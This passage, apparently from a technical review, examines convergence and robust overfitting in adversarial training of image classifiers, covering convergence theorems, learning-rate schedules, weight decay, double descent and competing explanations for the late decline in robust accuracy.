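$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla L_S(\theta^t)\|_2^2\big] \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\delta}{\mu}.$$

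Here $\Delta$ is how far the starting loss is above its minimum, $\sigma^2$ bounds the noise in the gradients, $L$ and $L_{\theta x}$ bound how fast the gradients change, and $\mu$ is explained below. The left side is the average squared gradient over the run, which is small when the weights are near a stationary point. Halving the first term on the right takes four times as many updates. The second term doesn't depend on the number of updates $T$, so if the training attack stops short of maximizing the loss, extra epochs can't bring the bound below that term.

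The theorem assumes that the gradients change smoothly with the weights and the image, that their noise has bounded variance, and that the loss is strongly concave in the image throughout the permitted region, with curvature at least $\mu$. The third assumption is the demanding one, since it means the loss has a single rounded peak around every training image, like the one in the table.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the attack's problem is typically not concave, but cited work on distributionally robust optimisation to support the assumption that it is. The assumption fails for common networks. A network built from ReLUs, components that pass positive signals and block negative ones, is piecewise linear in its input when its weights are fixed. The cross-entropy loss is convex on each linear piece, whereas the theorem requires concavity. The theorem also assumes a constant learning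 rate, but Wang and colleagues cut the rate at epochs 60 and 100 in their experiments.

*Smoothing Meets Perturbation* (2026) drops the minimum-curvature requirement and assumes only that the inner problem is concave. It also distinguishes optimisation-stationary points, where the worst-case loss is flat in the weights, from game-stationary points, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss and no small change to the attack raises it. Adding a smoothing term to the algorithm speeds convergence to both kinds of point, while perturbing the attacker's side speeds convergence only to game-stationary points. However, a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss violates even the weaker concavity assumption.

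*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) requires very wide networks instead of concavity. It also proves that attacks on the inputs of wide, randomly initialised networks converge, but such networks are closer to those at the start of a training run than at the end.

None of these results concerns test accuracy, so none predicts the shape of the curves in a real run. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) comes closest to a proof about robustness over time, but it studies ordinary training, using gradient descent on only two training points, −1 and 1. It proves that the robustness margin, the distance between the points and the decision boundary, converges slowly. The margin can keep improving after the network classifies both points correctly. It is unknown how far this carries over to adversarial training on images.

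### Why a curve goes flat

In practice people judge convergence from the curves, and a plateau can have several causes. Each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Check | Result that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate too large for further progress | Lower the rate tenfold for a few epochs | The training loss drops sharply |
| Learning rate near zero | Extend the run at a higher rate | The curves start to move again |
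| Too much regularisation, or too small a network | Read the robust training curve | It is flat and about as low as the test curve |
| Network still fitting its training images | Read the robust training curve and extend the run | It is still rising |
| Attack missing more errors | Strengthen the attack | Robust accuracy falls far below the plotted curve |

The effect of a large learning rate is easiest to see with one weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, which is lowest at zero. Suppose each gradient has random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ because each batch contains different images. With learning rate $\eta$, the weight drifts towards zero and then jitters around it. In the long run its variance is $\eta\sigma^2/\big(h(2-\eta h)\big)$, so for small $\eta$ the average loss stays about $\eta\sigma^2/4$ above the minimum. More epochs at the same rate don't reduce this excess, but a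 tenfold cut in the rate reduces it tenfold. The step size keeps the weight from settling at the minimum, much as it did in the PGD attack that alternated between 124 and 126.

A plateau of this kind is specific to one learning rate, and accuracy can rise or fall when the rate is lowered. Rice and colleagues continued training a public ImageNet model whose makers had trained it under an $\ell_2$ limit for 100 epochs at a rate of 0.1 and at least 10 more at 0.01. At 0.01 its accuracies showed no significant change, so the model could have appeared to have converged. After the rate was cut to 0.001, the accuracies changed again, and robust accuracy eventually fell.

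A plateau is guaranteed when the learning rate is close to zero. For example, in a cosine schedule that runs from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs, the learning rates of the last ten epochs add up to about 2% of the first epoch's rate. If the gradients are of similar size, those ten epochs together can move the weights about a fiftieth as far as the first epoch did. The schedule therefore flattens the end of the curve, however much the network has left to learn.

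Regularisation, which restrains a network from fitting its training data too closely, can make the robust accuracy curve level off even when the network performs badly. Rice and colleagues added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and tried four strengths. With the two weakest, robust test accuracy declined late in the run. With the two strongest, the decline disappeared and the training and test curves matched, but only because the network did badly on both. A network that is too small also levels off at low accuracy, so a natural next step is to repeat the run with a larger one. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width factor of a Wide ResNet from the usual 10 to 20, its best robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2%.

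If training accuracy keeps rising while test accuracy stays flat, the network is still changing, but not in ways that help on new images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) plots robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbation limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Late in the runs, training accuracy keeps rising while test accuracy falls, though it falls less at 2/255. A run with a small limit can therefore look converged on the test curve while training accuracy is still rising.

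### What different schedules do to the curves

Rice and colleagues compared five learning-rate schedules for PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Schedule | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, cut to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150 | 200 |
| Multiple | 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs until it reaches 0.01 | 500 |
| Linear | 0.1 for 100 epochs, a steady fall to 0.01 over 50, then 0.01 | 200 |
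| Cyclic | From 0 up to 0.2 at epoch 80, then down to 0 | 200 |
| Cosine | From 0.1 down to 0 along a cosine curve | 200 |

With the piecewise schedule, robust accuracy jumped just after the first learning rate cut and then began to fall. The other four schedules gave smoother curves with a smaller rise, and none matched the robust accuracy of the piecewise schedule's best checkpoint. In most of the runs the best checkpoint came well before the end, but with the cyclic schedule it came near the end, as the learning rate approached zero. Stretching the cyclic schedule to 300 epochs gave a similar curve, with lower robust accuracy at both the best and the final checkpoint.

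They also varied the piecewise schedule one setting at a time, and recorded the best robust accuracy under PGD-10. Moving the cut from epoch 100 to epoch 60 lowered it only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so 40 more epochs at a rate of 0.1 were worth 0.7 points at most. The depth of the cut mattered more. Cutting the rate to 0.05 gave 50.7%, to 0.03 gave 52.2%, to 0.01 gave 53.3% and to 0.006 gave 54.0%. This is what one would expect if the high learning rate, and not a shortage of epochs, had been holding accuracy down before the cut. (The smallest of these differences are close to the noise between runs.)

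A shorter run can end at its peak. For FGSM training, Rice and colleagues used a 50-epoch cyclic schedule and finished with 46.78% robust accuracy, compared with 46.3% at the best checkpoint of their 200-epoch piecewise run. They had to choose the length carefully, because fewer epochs gave a worse final model and more epochs brought back the late decline. The 50-epoch curve alone shows no sign of that decline.

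The same thing happened with TRADES. Its original schedule cuts the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 and ends at epoch 100. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet on both this schedule and the longer piecewise one. Robust accuracy declined in every combination except the ResNet-18 on the short schedule. It did decline for the ResNet-18 on the longer schedule, so the plateau shows only that the short run ended early. Rice and colleagues attributed the plateau to the small network as well as the short schedule, which is plausible because small networks fit their training data more slowly.

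Training schedules differ so much between papers that the plateaus they report are hard to compare. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 methods on CIFAR-10 and found runs of 30 to 300 epochs, with initial learning rates for the stepwise schedules between 0.01 and 0.3. Some details matter little. For example, raising the learning rate gradually over the first 10 to 20 epochs changed AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 by no more than 0.4 points.

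*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the stepwise schedule, with 100 epochs of training and a tenfold cut in the learning rate after one third and again after two thirds. It compares optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. For a ResNet-18 under the 8/255 limit, the best checkpoint has 45.81% robust accuracy with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice, and 39.64% with AdamW, which scales the update for each weight separately. The newer Muon comes much closer to SGD. A run can therefore level off about six points lower because of its optimiser, and training for longer would not necessarily close the gap.

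### Why a flat clean curve is weak evidence

Clean accuracy often levels off at the same value in runs whose robustness differs widely. The best demonstration comes from Pang and colleagues, who trained a Wide ResNet-34-10 with three values of weight decay, all common in published work. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update. The table gives the results for the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy in each run.

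| Weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Clean accuracy varies by less than 0.3 points across settings, while PGD-10 accuracy varies by more than 7. The runs with lower weight decay learned faster at first, but their robust accuracy began to decline sooner. Someone who looked only at the clean curve, or only at the early epochs, might well have chosen the worst setting.

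The earlier decline does not fully explain the difference. Pang and colleagues repeated the two runs with low weight decay and cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before the decline would have begun. Clean accuracy again reached the third run's level, but robust accuracy was again lower than in the third run.

Their plots of the decision boundary suggest that this is because higher weight decay left more room between the images and the boundary, which improves robust accuracy but not clean accuracy.

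The same pattern appears in other settings. When Pang and colleagues raised the batch size for the Wide ResNet from 128 to 512 without changing the learning rate, clean accuracy went from 86.07% to 86.29% while PGD-10 accuracy fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. Quadrupling the learning rate to match the larger batches raised PGD-10 accuracy to 55.49% and barely changed clean accuracy. On ResNet-18, replacing SGD with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 83.20% and lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 53.58% to 48.87%.

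In the extreme case, no robustness is left. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that FGSM training with a random start, on the 200-epoch piecewise schedule, ended with a mean clean accuracy of 91.21% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% over three seeds. A variant that adds stronger noise before the FGSM step ended with a lower clean accuracy, 83.25%, but a robust accuracy of 36.98%.

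The two accuracies can also peak at different times within a single run. After every epoch, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) tested graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to one another. Accuracy under attack peaked when clean accuracy was already close to its final level, and further epochs made the networks more vulnerable.

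## The slow decline of robust accuracy late in training

In adversarial training, a network is often less robust at the end of the run than it was halfway through. Rice and colleagues documented this in 2020 with a Wide ResNet-28-10, which they trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD-10 for 200 epochs. Just after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100, test accuracy under PGD-10 jumped to 56.8%, the highest of the run. It then declined, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs. Between the same two points, clean test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%.

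In robust overfitting, robust training accuracy keeps rising while robust test accuracy falls, both measured with the same attack. Clean training accuracy stays above robust training accuracy, and clean test accuracy usually holds steady or rises a little.

Robust accuracy on training images and on test images can end far apart. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against PGD-7 for 150 epochs and evaluated it with AutoAttack. The final network had 89.3% robust accuracy on training images and 37.2% on test images. An earlier checkpoint from the same run had 45.4% on test images.

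In Rice and colleagues' run, the gap between clean and robust test accuracy widened from 29.3 to 38.0 points. The network still classified the unaltered test images correctly, but more of them now lay within 8/255 of the decision boundary.

Diagnosing robust overfitting requires a fall in robust test accuracy, not just a wide gap between robust training and test accuracy. When Stutz and colleagues limited the size of the weights, the final network had 61.0% robust accuracy on training images and 43.5% on test images, a gap of 17.5 points. Yet it did as well on the test images as the earlier checkpoint.

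### The decline across datasets and attacks

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on four datasets and with three training methods. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, and the clean accuracy before each arrow comes from that checkpoint. "Final" is an average over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Training | Threat model | Robust accuracy, best → final (%) | Change | Clean accuracy, best → final (%) | Change |
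|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | PGD | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0 → 54.4 | −6.6 | 89.8 → 90.0 | +0.2 |
| SVHN | PGD | $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 74.8 → 73.6 | −1.2 | 92.8 → 93.0 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8 → 48.6 | −8.2 | 86.1 → 86.6 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 71.6 → 68.9 | −2.7 | 88.7 → 89.0 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 46.3 → 40.2 | −6.1 | 86.4 → 87.6 | +1.2 |
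| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 70.8 → 68.4 | −2.4 | 89.5 → 90.1 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 55.0 → 49.4 | −5.6 | 84.1 → 85.0 | +0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 46.4 → 41.8 | −4.6 | 84.3 → 66.1 | −18.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1 → 21.4 | −6.7 | 52.7 → 54.1 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 43.2 → 37.5 | −5.7 | 62.5 → 60.1 | −2.4 |
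| ImageNet | PGD | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3 → 14.5 | −22.8 | 63.0 → 49.5 | −13.5 |
| ImageNet | PGD | $\ell_2$ | 37.0 → 5.2 | −31.8 | 59.9 → 36.8 | −23.1 |

Robust accuracy fell in all twelve runs, but clean accuracy did not always rise. It fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 under the $\ell_2$ limit, and by more on ImageNet under both limits. The evidence for the ImageNet decline is stronger under $\ell_2$, where clean accuracy fell by 23.1 points with a standard deviation of 6.8 points over the last five epochs. Under $\ell_\infty$, it fell by 13.5 points with a standard deviation of 14.3, so the size of that fall depends heavily on which epochs are averaged.

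Rice and colleagues also started the ImageNet runs differently, from public networks that others had trained. The $\ell_\infty$ network began at 33.6% robust accuracy and rose to 37.3% at one checkpoint before the long decline. Fine-tuning a fully trained robust network could therefore greatly reduce its robust accuracy.

The 18-point drop in clean accuracy for TRADES under $\ell_2$ is probably a special case. Rice and colleagues found no published settings for that combination, so they reused the attack settings from their PGD runs. TRADES reached a best robust accuracy of 46.4%, against 71.6% for PGD training under the same limit, which suggests that the settings were a poor fit for TRADES.

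On SVHN, the decline began before the first cut in the learning rate. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, robust test accuracy was already falling after the ninth epoch, and the first cut came at epoch 100. The SVHN runs started at a rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first cut. Rice and colleagues suggest that this rate was low enough for the model to overfit from the start. A researcher who looks for the decline only after a cut could miss it.

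### Telling the decline from noise

The best checkpoint's score is partly luck, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. If robust accuracy were flat for 100 epochs and each measurement had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, as at the end of the CIFAR-10 run, the highest of the 100 scores would be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 1 point, above the average. This effect is far too small to explain a fall of 8.2 points.

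The smallest decline in the table, 1.2 points in the SVHN run under $\ell_2$, is weaker evidence of overfitting. Scores over the last five epochs had a standard deviation of 0.27 points, and the best of 200 scores with that spread would beat their average by about 0.7 points without any overfitting. Accuracy also tends to fluctuate more earlier in a run, so chance may account for more than half of the decline.

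A large gap between the best and final robust accuracy can occur without a steady decline, as in Rice and colleagues' run with 500,000 extra images. The best checkpoint had 59.8% robust accuracy and the last five epochs averaged 52.9%, a difference of 6.9 points, which is slightly more than the fall on CIFAR-100 under $\ell_\infty$. But the smoothed curve was fairly flat, and the standard deviation over those five epochs was 4.32 points, so the gap came mostly from picking one high point on a very jagged curve.

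Comparing averages over several epochs, such as the ten around the peak and the last ten, removes most of this bias. Another solution is to choose the checkpoint on one set of images and score it on another. Stutz and colleagues chose theirs on 500 test images and scored it on 1,000 others, and their baseline's robust accuracy still fell by 8.2 points. Even if a quarter of the 1,000 images had changed outcome between the two checkpoints, the paired standard error of this drop would be only 1.6 points.

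The robust test loss can rise much faster than robust accuracy falls, so plots of the loss need to be interpreted separately. Suppose the network already misclassifies an attacked picture and gives the right class a probability of 10%. The cross-entropy loss on that picture is 2.3. If the probability drops to 1%, the loss doubles to 4.6, but accuracy stays the same.

In the baseline run of Stutz and colleagues, the robust test loss climbed to around 4, although a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. Most of the excess came from very confident wrong answers, but the loss also rose on images that the network classified correctly. Label smoothing reduced the late rise in loss, but final AutoAttack accuracy was 38.8%, barely above the baseline's 37.2%, so two runs can have very different loss curves and almost the same robust accuracy.

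### Telling it from a change in the attack

Switching from PGD-10 to AutoAttack partway through the log can produce a false decline of several points in robust accuracy. Scoring the earlier and later checkpoints again with identical settings corrects this.

Even with fixed settings, the attack might miss fewer errors in the later network, which would make robust accuracy appear to fall. Running a much stronger attack on both checkpoints would reveal this, because it would find most of the errors in the earlier network too. In the run by Stutz and colleagues, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 45.4% to 37.2%, which rules this out as the main explanation for the decline there.

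Robust accuracy on the training images distinguishes this decline, known as robust overfitting, from catastrophic overfitting. Multi-step attacks fool a network even on its training images after catastrophic overfitting, whereas they still mostly fail there after robust overfitting, as the 89.3% accuracy under AutoAttack shows. Rice and colleagues avoided catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training by using a step of 7/255, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

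### Telling it from a trade for clean accuracy

Robust accuracy also falls when a researcher deliberately trades some of it for clean accuracy, for example by lowering $\beta$ in TRADES. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this lowered robust accuracy by about 2.5 points, on average, for each point of clean accuracy gained.

The tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy is much worse late in training. Under the 8/255 limit on CIFAR-10, the PGD run lost about 16 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gained. The FGSM run lost about 5 and the TRADES run about 6. On ImageNet, and on CIFAR-100 under $\ell_2$, the networks lost both kinds of accuracy.

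If a researcher puts less weight on robustness, robust accuracy should drop on training and test images alike. In robust overfitting, it rises on the training images while falling on the test images, so the robust training curve helps tell the two apart. The TRADES runs of Rice and colleagues are a particularly clear case, because robust test accuracy fell even though $\beta$, the weight on robustness, stayed fixed throughout.

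### Why the training curves do not show it

The network is trained on attacked images, so rising robust training accuracy shows only that the optimisation is working. It would rise whether the network were learning features that carry over to new images or memorising the training images and their attacked versions. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths. At every width, robust training accuracy was higher at the end of the run than at the best checkpoint, while robust test accuracy was lower.

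A stronger attack on the training images doesn't reveal the decline either, because the model really is robust on those images. The decline is visible only on images outside the training set. A thousand of these are enough to detect a decline of this size, since Rice and colleagues computed a validation curve on 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and it closely matched the test curve.

### Whether longer training reverses the decline

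In ordinary training, a late fall in test accuracy is sometimes temporary. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs after replacing some training labels with random wrong ones. In large networks, test error fell, rose, and then fell again, so accuracy dipped and then recovered. This is double descent over epochs. Double descent over width is the same pattern across separate networks of increasing width, each trained for a long time.

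They connected the two through a quantity called effective model complexity. For a training procedure $T$, which includes the network and the number of epochs, it is

$$\mathrm{EMC}(T) = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ images} \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The EMC is the size of the largest training set that the procedure can fit almost perfectly. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 as a rule of thumb. Widening the network or training it for longer raises the EMC. They hypothesize that raising the EMC lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training images, but may raise it when the two numbers are close.

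Their informal explanation is that a procedure near this threshold can only just fit the data, so forcing it to fit a few wrong labels distorts everything else it has learned. A procedure well past the threshold can fit the data in many ways, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with little harm. The effect was strongest when the training set contained wrong labels. With correct labels, test error in the width experiments still peaked on CIFAR-100 but only plateaued on CIFAR-10.

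This gives some reason to hope for a second rise in robust accuracy. One can apply the same definition to adversarial training by counting errors on attacked training images. The baseline of Stutz and colleagues ended with errors on 10.7% of these images, close to the 10% rule of thumb. By that standard, the run stopped in the range where test accuracy can fall under the hypothesis, and perhaps before it could recover.

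The evidence on width is encouraging but inconclusive. Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent over width in adversarial training, with a prominent peak in robust test error even when all labels were correct. Rice and colleagues confirmed it for $\ell_\infty$-bounded perturbations. As they widened their networks, final robust accuracy improved, worsened, and then began improving again at a width factor of 5.

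| Width factor | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 7.0 |

Doubling the width from 10 to 20 raised both accuracies, but most of the decline in robust accuracy remained. Rice and colleagues found a significant gap between the best and final checkpoints at every width they tried. They concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena, because wider networks end up more robust, while longer training makes a network of any width less robust.

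That conflicts with the idea that width and training time are two ways of raising the same complexity. The position of the turn also conflicts with it. The hypothesis predicts that the turn comes near the point where the networks fit their attacked training images, but at a width factor of 5 they were still far from fitting them.

The experiments are too short to rule out a much later recovery. The longest CIFAR-10 run by Rice and colleagues lasted 500 epochs, compared with 4,000 for the longest runs by Nakkiran and colleagues. Training for 4,000 epochs with PGD-10 would take about as much computation as 44,000 epochs of ordinary training, so for practical purposes the decline is permanent.

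Later work also gives less reason to hope for double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that the effect should disappear under common practices such as early stopping, and notes that it is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. It also notes that the dip as width increases depends on measuring complexity by the number of weights, which may be a poor measure for neural networks.

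### How the decline depends on the attack radius

Ordinary training, where the permitted change is zero, rarely shows a comparable decline. In the CIFAR-10 curves of *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, the decline grows as the limit on the change rises from 2/255 to 8/255. The paper also gives results for larger limits. The last two columns are computed from the accuracies it reports.

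| Limit | Epoch 10 (%) | Best (%) | Last (%) | Fall (points) | Fall as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 3.2 | 10% |

Late in training, robust accuracy falls less as the limit rises above 8/255. The paper treats this as a sign that robust overfitting becomes milder, and explains it by what the networks learn early on. A simpler explanation is that these networks have less robust accuracy to lose. The fall is about the same proportion of the best score at all three limits, and there are too few runs for the differences between 10%, 11% and 12% to be meaningful.

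The results of Rice and colleagues for the two norms fit this picture on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy under PGD training fell by 8.2 points for $\ell_\infty$ and 2.7 for $\ell_2$. Changing all 3,072 intensities by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The $\ell_2$ limit of 128/255 allows a length of only 0.5, so the attacker can change the image much less overall. On CIFAR-100, however, the falls were 6.7 and 5.7 points, so attack size cannot be the only factor.

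### The decline in recent networks

The pattern still appeared in the 2025 runs, after several years of improvements to adversarial training. The 8/255 network was a ResNet-18 trained with a popular set of refinements and the same 200-epoch schedule as in 2020. Its robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108, eight epochs after the first cut in the learning rate. The last checkpoint was still more robust than the network at epoch 10, so the late epochs undid only part of the progress.

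The evidence for newer architectures is weaker and less direct, because it comes from a change in features rather than a fall in robust accuracy. The paper also compares the best and last checkpoints of DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. As in the ResNet-18, the last checkpoint relies less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. This suggests that the transformer goes through the same late change.

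A different kind of decline appears in vision-language models. CLIP, the best known of them, learned from about 400 million image-text pairs. It classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes it wasn't trained to recognise. Prompt tuning replaces the general words in the phrase with learned vectors, and adversarial prompt tuning trains those vectors on adversarial images.

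Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, tracked the robust test loss of a CLIP model during adversarial prompt tuning on Caltech101, a dataset of object photographs, with perturbations limited to 4/255. The loss stayed stable on new pictures from the training classes but rose steadily on classes that were absent from training. They call this robust generalization overfitting, to distinguish it from robust overfitting, in which test performance worsens on the training classes.

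Loss can rise without accuracy falling, so the final accuracies matter. The next table compares accuracy under PGD-100 for APT, a standard form of adversarial prompt tuning, and TeCoA, an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP that uses ordinary phrases as prompts. APT was trained on 16 images per class.

| Dataset | Training classes: TeCoA (%) | Training classes: APT (%) | New classes: TeCoA (%) | New classes: APT (%) |
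|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 49.45 | 65.07 | 54.37 | 42.03 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 23.48 | 54.81 | 22.36 | 5.33 |
| Mean of 11 datasets | 14.62 | 27.40 | 16.14 | 10.96 |

APT was more robust than TeCoA on the training classes but less robust on new classes in nine of the eleven datasets. In the other two, cars and aircraft, both methods scored below 4% on new classes. TeCoA also did better on new classes under AutoAttack, with a mean robust accuracy over ten of the datasets of 13.18%, compared with 8.56% for APT, so the choice of attack doesn't explain the difference.

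However, much of the loss on new classes is not specific to attacks. APT's mean clean accuracy on them was 30.13%, compared with 42.16% for TeCoA, a larger gap in percentage points than the one in robust accuracy. In relative terms, APT's clean accuracy was 29% lower and its robust accuracy 32% lower. The tuned prompts seem to have become worse at recognising new classes in general, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks kept their clean accuracy.

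The robust accuracy curves that Chen and colleagues plotted for the training classes did not show this decline, even on images outside the training set. Researchers can detect it only by holding out whole classes and tracking robust accuracy on them separately.

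## Why robust accuracy declines, and when it does not

An explanation of robust overfitting has to account for why robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on new ones, and why ordinary training of the same network on the same images rarely produces a similar pattern. Researchers have proposed several overlapping explanations, and much of the evidence for each would also fit one or two of the others.

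### Memorising labels that are too confident

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decline to the training labels. The standard label for a dog picture is one-hot, which means it assigns a probability of 1 to "dog" and 0 to everything else. But some dog pictures look rather like cats, and a permitted change can increase the resemblance. Complete certainty is the wrong target for these pictures, so the one-hot label acts like an incorrect one. On this account, the network fits the easy images first and memorises the hard ones after the learning rate drops, which reduces its robustness on new images.

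Networks can certainly memorise this much. When Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES still reached almost 100% clean and robust training accuracy. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation made little difference to this ability. PGD training with random labels failed to converge, and they traced the failure to unstable gradients. Let $J$ be the loss on the worst permitted version of a picture and $L$ the loss on the unaltered picture. If moving a picture by a distance $d$ changes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights by at most $Kd$, then

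$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1) - \nabla J(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla L(\theta_1) - \nabla L(\theta_2)\| + 2\epsilon K .$$

As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term on the right shrinks but the second does not, because a tiny change in the weights can make the attack produce a quite different image. The bound allows the gradient to jump but does not prove that it does. In measurements, gradients changed abruptly under PGD training and more smoothly under TRADES, which has a clean loss term. PGD training could also fit random labels if it started with the clean loss and gradually shifted to the adversarial loss.

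Two observations support the idea that some images have unsuitable labels. Robust accuracy did not decline when the perturbation limit was small, and the same images were hard for different networks. Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds and ranked the training images by each network's adversarial loss. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.85, so for about 92% of pairs of images, the same image had the higher loss in both networks.

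Neither observation shows that the labels are harmful. An image can be hard for every network and still have a suitable label, and the other explanations also predict little decline under a weak attack.

Changing the labels is a better test. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's own predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \text{loss} = L\big(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i\big) + w\,\|f_\theta(x_i') - \hat p_i\|_2^2 .$$

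Here $x_i'$ is the attacked image, $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1, and the weight $w$ rises to 30 during training. If the network's predictions for an image have had low confidence from the start, the penalty keeps them from becoming highly confident later.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% at the best checkpoint to 41.84% at the end of plain PGD training. With temporal ensembling, it fell from 50.59% to 49.62%. With label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, it still fell 4.63 points, about four fifths of the decline under plain training. With co-teaching, in which two networks filter each other's training images, it fell only 1.11 points.

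This is roughly what one would expect if a minority of hard images caused the damage. But temporal ensembling and co-teaching may also make the network fit its training set less closely overall, so the results don't show whether the damage comes from unsuitable labels or from too much fitting of any kind.

### A learner that outruns the attack

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats adversarial training as a game between the attack and the weight updates, whose balance depends on the learning rate. At a high learning rate, the two are balanced and robust accuracy stays level. After the rate is cut, the updates can fit finer detail, and the network learns to resist the attacks on its training images by memorising them.

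In one set of runs of up to 1,000 epochs, robust test accuracy did not decline as long as the learning rate stayed at 0.1. Whenever the rate was cut, the decline began immediately. With the cuts, robust training accuracy eventually reached 94.67%.

Their account of how this lowers robust accuracy on new images depends on non-robust features, patterns that help to identify a class but that a permitted change can reverse. Suppose the attack adds a faint dog-like pattern to a training picture of a cat, and the network answers "dog". After the cut, the network memorises this picture as a cat and so learns, wrongly, that the dog-like pattern indicates a cat. An attacker can then easily push the answer for a new picture of a dog to "cat" by strengthening a pattern that dogs already have.

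Wang and colleagues tested the parts of this explanation separately. They collected attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. These checkpoints classified most of the images correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not. In another experiment, they added non-robust features to the training images and continued training from epoch 100 for ten epochs. Robust test accuracy fell more when the added features were stronger, and the effect was much weaker when the learning rate stayed high.

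The most distinctive prediction concerns pairs of classes. For example, if the network often mistook attacked training cats for dogs before the cut, it should increasingly mistake attacked test dogs for cats after it. Wang and colleagues found this correlation, and it strengthened as training went on. The errors also became more symmetrical. If $A$ is the table of how often each class is mistaken for each other class under attack, the spectral norm of $A - A^\top$, which measures asymmetry, fell from at least 350 before epoch 100 to at most 150 after epoch 200. Similarity between classes could explain the correlation, because cats and dogs are easy to confuse in both directions, but a general rise in confusion would not make the errors more symmetrical.

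The decline in robust accuracy does not seem to need a sudden cut in the learning rate. In the SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues, it began while the rate was still at its starting value of 0.01. This suggests that the low rate matters more than the drop, which fits the idea that small updates allow memorisation. It also weakens the explanation that robust accuracy declines because a change of schedule upsets a balance.

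Wang and colleagues divided the learning rate at epoch 100 by factors from 1 to 20, and the decline in robust accuracy grew steadily with the factor. This is consistent with any explanation that involves memorising individual images, because a high learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating too much to fit those images closely.

### Losing features that classes share

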